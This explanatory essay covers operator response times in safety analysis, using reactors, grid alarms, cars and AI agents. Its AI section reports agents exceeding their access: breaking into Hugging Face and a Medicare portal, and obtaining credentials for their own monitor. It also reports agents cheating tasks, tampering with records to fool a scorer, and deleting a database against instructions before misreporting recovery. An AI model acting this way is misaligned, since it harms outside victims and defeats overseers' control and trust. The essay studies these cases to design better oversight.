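An unreliable tool can fall out of use even if nobody decides to disable it. FirstEnergy had software that could predict which lines would overload if another one failed. Its automatic mode had given trouble since 1995, so staff ran it by hand when they had questions about the grid. On the afternoon of the blackout it was probably running, but nobody consulted it. These cases show that a safety analysis can't assume a lower alarm threshold will give operators more time, because they may respond more slowly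 or switch the monitor off. The cases don't show how many false alarms people will tolerate before they stop responding.

### One sensor, two protections

In an invented example, a monitor fails once in 100 demands and an operator once in 10. An analyst who counts them as independent layers of protection would expect both to fail once in 1,000 demands. But if both depend on one sensor that gives a false reading once in 100 demands, the chance that both fail is about 1.1%, eleven times the analyst's figure, because when the sensor is wrong, the monitor does nothing and the operator sees nothing unusual. A second operator watching the same display would lower the chance only to 1.01%. Giving the monitor and the first operator separate sensors would lower it to about 0.2%.

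The second set of interim measures at Comanche Peak had this weakness because crews were to check the same kind of neutron signal that had made the automatic system unreliable. They could avoid the faulty threshold by looking for any unexplained rise instead of waiting for the signal to double, but a detector that responded late would have misled them too. On the 737 MAX, the faulty sensor that activated MCAS also misled the pilots.

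More sensors of the same type don't fully solve the problem. If Comanche Peak had added detectors and interpreted their readings with the same generic curve, they would all have given the alarm too late. FirstEnergy's backup server didn't help either, since it took over the alarm program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. Protection is more independent when it relies on a different physical quantity. In the boiling water reactor, the prediction about water level was wrong for some plants, but a second trip based on steam pressure would still have shut down the reactor.

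A person can be such a second source, with information that the monitor lacks. Neighbouring utilities and power plants saw trouble on their own instruments that afternoon and reported it to FirstEnergy's operators by telephone. The operators checked the reports against their alarm screens, and for more than an hour they trusted the screens over the reports.

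## Can people or monitors stop an AI agent in time?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task in steps, such as running commands, editing files or opening web pages. The result of each step affects the next. Developers rely on people and automated monitors to keep agents within set limits, much as a reactor's safety analysis relies on its crew. But an agent can take many steps while a person reads one alert, and unlike a leaking valve, it may find a way around a barrier.

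### When the available time starts and ends

Oversight of agents takes three forms, each with its own response window.

| Form of oversight | Available time starts | Available time ends |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | When the agent asks | When the person answers, because the agent waits |
| Review during or after an action | When an alert or log entry reaches the reviewer | When nobody can undo the harm any more |
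| Stop control | When someone learns that the agent is doing harm | At the last moment when a stop would still take effect before the harm |

Slow approval does little harm unless the hazard grows while the agent waits. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, advises organizations that use agents for cyber defence to keep human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. That makes sense for an action such as shutting down a server, but an intruder can do more damage while the agent waits for approval.

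Review can only prevent harm that is still reversible. If an agent overwrites a file, a reviewer can restore it from a backup an hour later. An irreversible action is itself the point of no return, so if an alert arrives 20 seconds afterwards, the time available to stop the action is minus 20 seconds.

The software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported such a case in July 2025. A coding agent made by the company Replit deleted his live database although he had told it to change nothing, and he found out too late to stop it. The agent's output also wrongly stated that he could not restore the data. Being able to restore it limited the harm.

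A stop control takes time to work because the stop command must reach every running copy of the agent. That delay must be subtracted from the available time, like the two hours needed to lower a reactor's pressure.

### What an agent can do in ten minutes

As a made-up example, suppose an agent acts every 5 seconds, and a person needs 10 minutes to notice an alert, understand it and stop the agent. The agent takes 120 actions in that time, and 1,000 such agents take 120,000. If one action in 10,000 causes irreversible harm, a single agent would probably cause none before it is stopped, but 1,000 agents would take about 12 irreversibly harmful actions.

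People can't read that much afterwards either. At 10 seconds per action, 120,000 actions would take one reviewer 333 hours, or two weeks without a break. Approval in advance is more manageable if only some actions need it. If 1% did, and each approval took 30 seconds, the thousand agents would keep 60 people constantly busy. With fewer people, requests would pile up as they did for the robotaxis, although an agent sends no more requests while it waits for an answer.

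The best real figure for how fast agents act comes from a July 2026 incident in which agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Dubach's blog post, which draws on the company's own timeline, adds up the daily totals to 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July. Together, the agents took roughly one action every 20 seconds, or about 30 during a ten-minute response. The true rate was probably higher, because Hugging Face could count only the actions it reconstructed. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports "tens of thousands" of automated actions over a weekend.

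How soon the first damaging action comes matters more than the number of actions. On 11 July, the first leak of confidential data came three minutes after the agents uploaded a file that started the attack on Hugging Face's production systems.

### How long it took to notice

Several incidents came to light in 2026 in which agents entered other organizations' systems during a developer's own tests or research.

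| Incident | Action | Detection | Containment | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion by OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July | By Hugging Face, no later than 13 July; by OpenAI, 19–20 July | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July; OpenAI began stopping runs on 19 July | By Hugging Face, 16 July; by OpenAI, 21 July |
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia, entered by an OpenAI agent | 18 June | 11 August | No continuing access to end | To the agency, 10 September; to the public, 24 September |
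| Breaches during Anthropic's evaluations | From April | – | – | 30 July |

OpenAI's dates for the first incident come from its August 2026 technical report. Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion about a week before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it did not know who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

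In the Medicare case, an agent was researching public spending on medicines. After the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's site refused it some data, it entered a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to place the access at about 4 to 5 am on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

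OpenAI took 54 days to notice, then another 30 days to tell anyone in Australia. It emailed a mailbox for public tip-offs, which Services Australia checks once a day, and the agency found the message after almost 36 hours. The weakness was not confirmed until 15 September. The prime minister's office heard of it nine days after the email was sent.

A faster email could not have stopped the agent, whose access was apparently over within an hour. But the delay mattered because it left the same weakness open to anyone else for almost three months. Australia's own monitors also missed the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

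Victims usually can't stop an agent that someone else is running. They can only block it, and it may come back another way. Fortune (2026) reports that in June, moderators of a German wiki began deleting pages that OpenAI's agents had created there, and one agent posted a workaround for the others. The activity ended abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers who found the pages inferred that OpenAI staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. If so, only the developer had an effective way to stop the agents, and the moderators' best response would have been to call OpenAI.

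OpenAI explained its silence about cases like this in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend, as a research question to write up in publications. But it treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it the day after tracing it. How staff labelled an event may therefore have affected the reporting time more than the event's severity did.

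Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, the company whose response is in question. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days there as outside reviewers for the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, but their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, does not cover OpenAI's response on 19 July. It examines how the agents behaved from 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose.

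### Five and a half hours on 19 July

In OpenAI's account of 19 July, a security monitor raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about unusual activity inside the company's research systems. The activity turned out to come from agents in ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. By 14:43 the agents had stolen access credentials and were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

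If the harm to prevent is the theft of the secrets, the available time was 160 minutes and the response took 334, so the margin was minus 174 minutes.

OpenAI has since set a goal for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and if the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

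| Case | Available time | Required time | Time margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July, as it happened | 160 min | 334 min | −174 min |
| 19 July, under the new goals | 160 min | 60 min | +100 min |
| 11 July, if the first cue had been the upload to Hugging Face | 3 min | 60 min | −57 min |

A one-hour response time would have been enough on 19 July, assuming the stop itself took less than 100 minutes. On 11 July, it would have been far too slow unless the cue had come earlier. OpenAI claims its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents had been reaching the internet since 8 July. But because engineers improved the monitors after this incident, their ability to catch it is weaker evidence that they would catch the next one.

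OpenAI's 30-minute figures happen to match the nuclear convention, but they are targets for how fast people should respond, and the company presents them without measurements of how long its responders take. ONR's 30 minutes is a period in which the analyst may not count on people at all.

OpenAI also plans to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, much as an automated car can stop when its driver does not take over. The calculation would no longer need to account for the slowest responders, but it would still need to include the wait before the automatic stop.

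Even a prompt decision to stop can take days to carry out. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported on 23 July that all work with the model family involved had stopped. It then found another copy of a model from that family in use and shut it down on 29 July. Stopping an agent also doesn't remove what it has set up. An administrator account that an agent created on 19 July existed for eight hours, and responders were already stopping the runs for most of that time.

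### The alert that nobody acted on

On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, the same kind of monitor alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Responders correctly linked it to agents in a hacking test that were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, so time was not the main problem in this case.

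In the NRC's terms, that is a mistake rather than a late response. A person was present, had the facts and could have intervened. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like an attack, which may be why the alert did not seem urgent.

A week later the agents' activity overloaded the service, and responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, repaired it and let the tests resume on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again by a different route. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not realize that the agents had been communicating with each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

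More alerts would not necessarily have helped. The later review that uncovered the Medicare breach covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. If a monitor raised a false alarm on one run in a million (an invented rate), it would page someone 1,000 times per billion runs. Pausing work after each unresolved page is cautious, but staff under pressure to keep research going will be tempted to call an alert false.

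### Testing as an omitted operating state

OpenAI had monitors that might have caught the agents, but they covered other uses of its models. Its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, had focused on agents that staff used for coding, not on research and test runs. For customers, OpenAI also screens out dangerous requests and offers an automatic reviewer, a second model that checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen. It ran the hacking tests without these protections to measure the models' full capabilities.

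The tests were run with safeguards off because leaving them on would underestimate the danger of a model whose safeguards later fail. But this meant that the agents with the fewest restrictions also had the least supervision. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 under the software and instructions that customers' agents run with. An analyst who used evidence from customers' agents to predict behaviour in tests would have underestimated this tendency by about that factor.

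The test conditions made the problem worse. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the discussion. A safety analysis based on short, solvable tasks would have missed this behavior. About 1,200 agents used the board, according to Greenblatt (2026), and within four hours they had found a way to cheat on any task.

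The Medicare agent was also internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI has reported further cases in which its models reached the public internet during outside organizations' hacking tests, including some by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI notes that these happened under "reduced-safeguard configurations that did not reflect ordinary deployment". This accurately describes a gap in the analysis, similar to the gap left when engineers analysed reactors at full power but not during maintenance.

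OpenAI's written rules had a similar gap. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies a process for assessing severe risks to models the company has released. The process covers models in internal use only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model that circumvents oversight. A research prototype that nobody planned to release could easily be left out.

### What the rules require

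Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, override its output, and stop it safely with a button or similar procedure. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

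The article sets no response time like ONR's 30 minutes or the 10 seconds for automated cars. It requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks and autonomy, so a developer could reasonably argue that a fast agent needs a fast stop. But a stop button may comply with the wording even if a person reaches it after the agent's 120th action.

The EU has also postponed its high-risk rules, which include these duties, to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The tests in which OpenAI's agents escaped were meant to be isolated, so Article 14 might not have covered them even if it had been in force.

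Australia has concentrated on reporting. On 10 November 2026, its government accepted recommendations that would require AI companies to report immediately when a model acts out of control. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) notes that the announcement sets no deadlines or penalties and does not define when a model counts as out of control. Without a definition, a company could still treat such behavior as a research result rather than an incident for weeks.

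OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company would support mandatory disclosure. He said it now monitors tests in real time, with an alarm for unexpected internet use, which allowed it to tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. For Medicare, it had taken 84 days. This one case is encouraging, but the 48 hours is a reporting time and doesn't show how soon anyone stopped the agent.

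### Safety cases for agents still in the laboratory

Another approach would require a developer to argue in advance that its controls are good enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for development, including training and fine-tuning, as well as release. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases that would cover containment and monitoring.

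Containment and monitoring belong in one argument because each sets a requirement for the other. A sandbox, the isolated environment in which a test runs, provides available time if it holds after the first sign of trouble, and the monitors and responders must finish within that time. In the ExploitGym case, responders brought the repaired service back online early on 6 July, and the agents had got past it less than 47 hours later. An alert and a stop within an hour would have fitted easily into that period, but the 334 minutes of 19 July would have used up more than a tenth of it, and the 54 days of the Medicare case would have far exceeded it.

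Anyone making this argument would also have to show that one failure can't defeat both layers, which is harder for agents than for pumps. On 19 July the agents obtained credentials for the monitoring tool, although OpenAI does not report that they used them to disable it. The models in the earlier tests also tried to tamper with records to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors see, and it found little evidence that the models were trying to deceive human reviewers. Based on this evidence, an analyst could treat the monitors as partly independent, but could not assume that they fail at random.

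### Is human oversight only nominal?

Critics argue that many rules requiring a person in the loop do little more than reassure people. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, concluded that people are largely unable to do the checking these policies expect, and that the policies can therefore legitimize faulty systems. Research on vigilance supports this, finding that people check automation less as it proves reliable.

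Approval figures seem to support the critics. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

But an approval rate can't show whether people are reviewing requests carefully. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and someone who clicked "yes" every time would approve 100%. The useful figure is the share of harmful requests that people refuse, which a developer could measure only by knowing which requests were harmful. Claude Code's users refused 7% of requests, which shows that some of them read the requests, but not that they refused the right ones.

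In the Anthropic study, experienced users interrupted the agent more often than beginners did, which suggests that they were still overseeing it but had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is a sensible use of attention if the harmful steps are reversible. But if the agent is about to delete something that has no backup, it would wait for a user who approves each step, while a user who is only watching may have no time to stop it.

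A stronger reply is to ask people for fewer decisions. The Australian advice is to require human approval only for high-impact actions, and OpenAI's automatic reviewer checks risky steps first, then blocks them or asks the user. OpenAI tested that reviewer on actions from the Hugging Face incident, and in each test it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. The result is preliminary, and whoever receives the flag must still act on it. OpenAI's staff had an alert and a correct explanation for it on 27 June, with two weeks to spare, but they let the agents continue.

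## How can a system be kept safe when the response time is uncertain?

Better measurements can reduce the uncertainty about how fast people respond, but they can't remove it. Designers can also change the system so that a slow response does less harm. The right change depends on the operating state, because operators can have several times as long to respond in one state of a machine as in another.

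### A batch reactor with two response windows

A hypothetical chemical reactor makes its product one batch at a time. The reaction gives off heat, which a cooling system removes. If the cooling fails, the mixture heats up and reacts faster, which heats it further, until the reaction runs away. The time from cooling failure to runaway is 25 minutes in normal operation but only 9 minutes during charging, when operators are feeding in a fresh ingredient.

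In both states, the high-temperature alarm sounds 3 minutes after the cooling fails. The corrective action is to inject a quench, a liquid that stops the reaction, and it takes 2 minutes to work.

- Available time in normal operation = 25 − 3 − 2 = 20 minutes.
- Available time during charging = 9 − 3 − 2 = 4 minutes.

Runaway occurs less than three times as fast during charging, but the operator has only a fifth as much time to respond, because the same 5 minutes are subtracted from both times to runaway.

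Suppose the crews respond like those in the first invented example, with a median of 6 minutes and a log standard deviation of 0.5. About 0.8% of responses would be late in normal operation, and 79% would be late during charging. If the reactor spends a tenth of its time charging, just under 9% of all responses would be late, which would satisfy the one-in-ten limit common in the chemical industry. An analyst who tested only this overall figure would approve a reactor whose operators usually respond too late during charging.

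### Six remedies, from removing the hazard to training

Engineers can remove the hazard in the risky state, slow it, detect it earlier, add an automatic action, provide a safe fallback state, or train and staff for faster responses. Options earlier in this list generally demand less of the responder, though an automatic action demands less than an earlier alarm does. The automatic action usually costs more than the alarm, however, and can activate when it shouldn't.

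If a hazard can't arise in a given state, nobody has to respond to it. One American plant's NRC operating rules require staff to secure closed every valve that isolates unborated water during refuelling. If they find one unsecured, they must immediately stop work on the core and start securing the valve. This barrier depends on people applying it correctly, and Millstone's staff once locked such a valve partly open. Interlocks, which physically or electrically block a dangerous combination of valve positions, depend less on memory. The NRC's *Issue 129*, on accidental draining of a shut-down reactor, found that about half of operating plants had interlocks against opening the fastest drain path, but not all of those plants had operating rules that governed their use. For the batch reactor, an interlock could block charging unless the cooling is running, though the cooling could still fail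 halfway through.

Slowing the hazard gives every responder more time. Comanche Peak's option of running only one makeup pump did this, but in the illustrative drained reactor one pump still left just 6.4 minutes. Charging the batch reactor at half speed might double the runaway time to 18 minutes and give the operators 13 minutes to respond. Because charging would also take twice as long, the cooling would be twice as likely to fail during that time. The change would still be worthwhile, because the chance of a late response would fall from 79% to 6%.

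An earlier cue helps less here. An alarm on the coolant flow could sound half a minute after the cooling fails, instead of after the mixture has warmed up, but this would give the operator only 2.5 more minutes to respond.

| Change to charging | Available time | Crews too late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 min | 79% |
| Coolant-flow alarm | 6.5 min | 44% |
| Half speed | 13 min | 6% |
| Both | 15.5 min | 3% |

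Earlier detection is attractive because it is cheap. For boron dilution, NRC staff estimated that a monitor to warn operators sooner would cost $50,000 per plant, according to a document that Cronenberg attached to his summary. A version built to safety standards that also started adding boron automatically would have cost $300,000. But an alarm helps only while it is in service, and in 1985 the NRC found that some plants' rules let staff take dilution alarms out of service.

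Automatic action is the obvious choice when the time available is shorter than a typical operator response. For example, during some maintenance on the APR1000, a Korean reactor designed to meet European utilities' requirements, a crew drains the coolant to about the middle of the main pipes, which leaves much less water to keep the fuel cool. An automatic system controls the water level in this state, and operators step in only if it fails.

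Kim, Song and colleagues (2022), in *The sensitivity analysis without credit to operator action for 30 minutes*, recalculated the plant's risk as if operators did nothing in the first half hour. For faults inside the plant's own systems, the estimated frequency of core damage rose by 119% at power but only 8% in shutdown. For internal floods during shutdown, it rose by 108%, so the design still depends heavily on operators in those floods. Automation can also be switched off when it is needed. Every plant in the NRC's drainage review had an automatic system to isolate the leak, but not every plant's rules required it to be active during shutdown cooling.

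A fallback state removes the deadline for the operator's response if the system can reach that state and remain there safely. Switching off is a poor fallback for a moving car. Lane centering, for example, steers a car to keep it in its lane. According to an owner's manual cited in a 2018 study by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the system may warn an inattentive driver and switch off within 5 seconds. The study also cites some research suggesting that drivers may need about 10 seconds to refocus on the road. Nobody would then be steering for about 5 seconds, and a car at 100 km/h would travel about 140 metres in that time. Some designs keep the automatic speed control running after the steering stops.

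Stopping isn't always safe either. Waymo's cars have blocked emergency vehicles by stopping. In the batch reactor, stopping the feed wouldn't be enough, because the ingredients already in the vessel would keep reacting. The safe state is a quenched batch, which requires a working valve and enough quench in the tank.

Training and staffing can help, but they come last because the system still needs a fast response every time. Lee and colleagues recommend clearer alarm procedures that spell out the operator's steps, which should cut the time spent deciding what to do. A company can also let several people stop an operation without asking a supervisor. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, notes that this allows faster action but can leave each person assuming that someone else will act. To get the share of late crews below 10% during charging, the company would have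 to cut the median response from 6 minutes to about 2. Crews might achieve that in a drill, but it would be hard to maintain on a night shift a year later.

The two states therefore need different remedies. In normal operation, 20 minutes is enough time for operators to respond if they have a clear alarm and a short procedure that they practise. During charging, they would have 4 minutes, so the reactor needs an automatic quench, which takes seconds. Coolant flow should trigger the quench, rather than the temperature sensor used for the operators' alarm, so that one faulty sensor can't disable both. Charging at half speed would also be sensible, and it might serve as a temporary measure until the company installs the quench.

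### A table of states and failures

The batch reactor was easy to fix because someone had thought to analyse charging. An analyst can find states that nobody has considered by making a table of operating states against failures and calculating the available time for each combination.

| Operating state | Cooling fails | Cooling fails in a power cut | Cooling fails with the alarm out of service |
|---|---|---|---|
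| Normal operation | 20 min | 16 min | 8 min |
| Charging | 4 min | 0 min | −8 min |
| Holding a finished batch | Not analysed | Not analysed | Not analysed |
| Empty for cleaning | No hazard | No hazard | No hazard |

The added figures are also invented. In a power cut, someone has to open the quench valve by hand, and the quench takes 6 minutes to work instead of 2. With the alarm out of service, operators check the temperature every 15 minutes, so they may learn of a failure up to 15 minutes late.

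If a cell is zero or negative, no operator response can be credited, however fast. "Not analysed" is also a useful entry, because it shows where the company should not rely on a response until someone has done the calculation. A missing analysis is much easier to overlook in a long written report.

Tables like this grow quickly. NHTSA's study described driving situations by four speed ranges, six types of road, whether the driver was carrying out a maneuver, and whether pedestrians were present. That gives 96 combinations. The study dropped impossible ones, such as very high speed on a local street, and used 48. It then considered each hazard at several levels of automation. An analyst can merge states that have the same physics and cue, but should record the reason, since a filled and a drained reactor needed separate limits in Millstone's analysis.

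### Asking whether an action can come too late

A table covers only the failures that someone lists. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) instead starts from the commands that keep a system safe. Analysts identify the harms to avoid, map who or what controls each process and what information they get back, and examine each command for ways it could cause harm. According to the *STPA Handbook*, a command can be unsafe if the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it is harmful, gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

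For the batch reactor's quench, this gives four questions:

- Could the cooling fail without anyone injecting the quench?
- Could someone inject it when the vessel is too full to hold it?
- Could it come more than 4 minutes after the alarm during charging, or more than 20 in normal operation?
- Could someone stop it before enough has gone in?

The third question has two numbers because the handbook requires analysts to state the context in which a command is unsafe, which brings the operating state into the analysis. STPA does not supply the numbers. In the handbook's example, an aircraft's automatic brakes engage too late after touchdown, and the limit in seconds is marked "TBD". Someone has to calculate it from the runway length and the aircraft's speed.

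NHTSA's analysts used STPA alongside an older method that goes through a system's functions one by one. A car that neither the driver nor the automation is steering appeared as a separate hazard only in the STPA analysis. The analysts then merged it with the broader hazard of a badly coordinated handover. This is one modest example, but an analysis of the software alone or the driver alone could easily miss this kind of gap.

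STPA can also leave out some hazards. NHTSA's study covered malfunctioning electronics and excluded cases where working sensors misread the road. Ward (2020) explains in *Automated Lane Keeping Regulations* that car makers treat these cases under a separate standard, ISO 21448. In the Tempe crash, the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian even though nothing was broken, so an analysis limited to malfunctions would not have covered that problem.

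### Timing in the vehicle safety standard

ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, uses the fault-tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) gives the 2018 definition as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. The car's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that interval. For the batch reactor, the closest equivalents are the 25 and 9 minutes, not the 20 and 4, because the interval starts at the fault and includes the wait for a cue.

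Suppose a car's steering assistance fails 0.9 metres from the lane marking, and the car drifts towards it at half a metre per second. It reaches the marking after 1.8 seconds. NHTSA cites one study in which inattentive drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a sound or vibration. If the car detects the fault in 0.3 seconds and such a driver responds, the correction begins 1 second after the failure. A driver who needs 10 seconds is too late, and only a backup in the car could keep it in its lane.

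The end of the interval is harder to determine than the start. Engineers can record when a fault occurs, but the 2024 paper reports that current practice relies on subjective judgement for when the hazardous event begins. This limits the value of a precise detection time. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) found that the standard requires engineers to identify and divide the interval but offers very little guidance on how to do so.

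ISO 26262 deals with people through controllability, the ability of those involved to avoid harm through "timely reactions". It has four classes, from C0, controllable in general, through C1, simply controllable, and C2, normally controllable, to C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable. Engineers combine this class with the severity of the harm and how often the car is in the situation to get a rating from A to D, where D demands the most rigorous development. (Lesser risks need only ordinary quality management.)

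For cars that steer and control speed but require a watchful driver, NHTSA's analysts rated five hazards twice. Four were rated B with an attentive driver and D, the strictest rating, with a driver who could not take over immediately. The fifth, in which the system actively steers the car out of its lane, was rated D in both cases. The analysts treated inattention as foreseeable and held the equipment to stricter safety requirements, whereas Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond quickly helped justify a lower hazard rating for MCAS. The controllability classes behind these ratings are coarse, and NHTSA found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on how to apply them to automated vehicles. For vehicles that might have no steering wheel, it assumed C3, the least controllable class.

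### Recording the time as an assumption

A response time that was correct when an engineer calculated it can later become wrong, even if nobody changes the calculation. The *STPA Handbook* illustrates this with the 2002 midair collision over Überlingen, Germany. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its designers assumed that pilots would follow it even if an air traffic controller told them otherwise, and that airlines would train them to do so. The airline involved had not met the training assumption for a long time, and apparently either nobody was responsible for checking or whoever was responsible did not check.

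The control center was also supposed to have two controllers on duty, but it had been running with fewer at night. Maintenance work had disabled the controller's audible conflict alert without his knowledge. Each change made a timely response less likely, and someone could have discovered both before the collision by checking whether the center still operated as assumed.

The handbook recommends recording each such assumption with how and when someone will check it and what to do if it proves false. It also recommends assigning responsibility for the checks and naming "signposts", events that trigger a new check, such as an increase in air traffic. For the batch reactor, a record might look like this:

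| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Assumption | In normal operation, operators start the quench within 20 minutes of the alarm |
| Owner | The plant's operations manager |
| Evidence | A heating calculation for the 25 minutes; unannounced drills with every crew for the response |
| States covered | Normal operation with power and the alarm available |
| States not covered | Charging, holding a finished batch, power cuts |
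| Triggers for a new check | New recipe, larger batch, changed alarm setting, smaller crew, moved valve |
| If it proves false | Start no new batches until an automatic quench covers this state |

One person should be responsible for the whole margin. Otherwise a process engineer may approve a recipe that runs away in 18 minutes while a manager cuts the night crew, and each may judge the change acceptable using an old value for the other's figure. The list of states not covered is important because without it a later reader may apply the 20-minute figure to the reactor in general. None of this helps if managers ignore a failed check, and the handbook warns that many organizations are slow to act even on clear signs of rising risk.

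### Should every fault get the same 30 minutes?

Using a single fixed time, such as the 30 minutes in Korean safety analyses, is much simpler than keeping such records for every action. Lee and colleagues consider the 30-minute assumption too conservative because the fault does more damage in the calculation than it would in the plant. For example, if coolant escapes at a constant rate, waiting 30 minutes instead of 7 makes the calculated spill more than four times as large.

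They propose using the frequency categories of ANSI/ANS-58.8 instead. Operators would get credit for a single action after 7 minutes for faults expected at least once in ten years, 14 minutes for faults expected once in ten to a hundred years, and 26 minutes for rarer faults. Shorter times would increase the calculated margin without changing the plant.

The argument for a uniform response time is that it leaves little room for optimism. Designers who need a short response time have an incentive to estimate one, and a reviewer can't easily disprove an estimate for an event that has never happened. Salem's owner based its assumption of 11.3 minutes on trials that omitted the hardest steps. British guidance guards against such optimism by using 30 minutes as a minimum, even if the analyst calculates a shorter time. A conservative rule may also protect people whom a risk estimate leaves out.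 The NRC's *Issue 104*, on whether to relax the boron dilution criterion, noted that any study of the change would have to consider workers standing above an open reactor.

Assuming a flat 30-minute response time is not conservative in every respect. Kim and Oh (2017) point out in *Operator Response Time Analysis Method for Important Human Actions* that the Korean analyses measure the 30 minutes from the start of the fault and don't include the time at which operators would see a cue, so a late cue could use up most of the 30 minutes. Pessimistic assumptions about the plant can make this problem worse. For a broken steam generator tube, the analysis starts with the water level just below the point that triggers a reactor shutdown, so the shutdown alerts operators early. In a realistic calculation, the level never gets that high and the cue comes later. The analyses also stop at the 30-minute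 mark, so they don't show how much longer operators could safely have taken to respond.

The proposed categories have the same problem. Lee and colleagues count their 7, 14 and 26 minutes from the start of the fault, although the diagnosis times in the method they use start at the alarm. In the batch reactor, an operator must inject the quench within 7 minutes of a cooling failure during charging. If the analyst counted a 7-minute credit from the start of the fault, the design would just pass, even though 79% of the invented crews would be late. If the analyst counted it from the alarm, the credit would end 10 minutes after the fault started, and the analyst would correctly reject the design. An analyst using the flat 30 minutes would also reject it, but would reject normal operation too, where fewer than one crew in a hundred would be late.

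Timings of Korean crews on specific faults would support shorter assumed response times if they started at the cue, included surprise and plausible mistakes, and covered enough crews to show that the slowest 5% still finished in time. Even then, they might support shorter times for individual faults but not for categories of fault, which predicted response times poorly in Beare and colleagues' trials.

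Evidence that approved estimates often fail when tested, or that plants can meet the uniform rule at low cost, would support the rule. The APR1000 study offers some evidence of low cost. With no operator action for 30 minutes, the plant's total core damage frequency rose by 66%, but Kim and colleagues expect it to stay below the European target of one in 100,000 reactor-years. It would do so if the original frequency was below about 0.6 in 100,000. However, the APR1000 has four separate sets of safety equipment, and an older plant might need expensive changes to get the same result.

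On present evidence, a uniform minimum looks like the better default for new designs, where adding automation is relatively cheap. The case for fault-specific times is stronger for existing plants, provided the owner has tested those times. Kim and Oh demand that the analysis include when the cue appears and the basis for that timing. Under either rule, this would show whether the crew has any of the credited time left when it learns of the fault.
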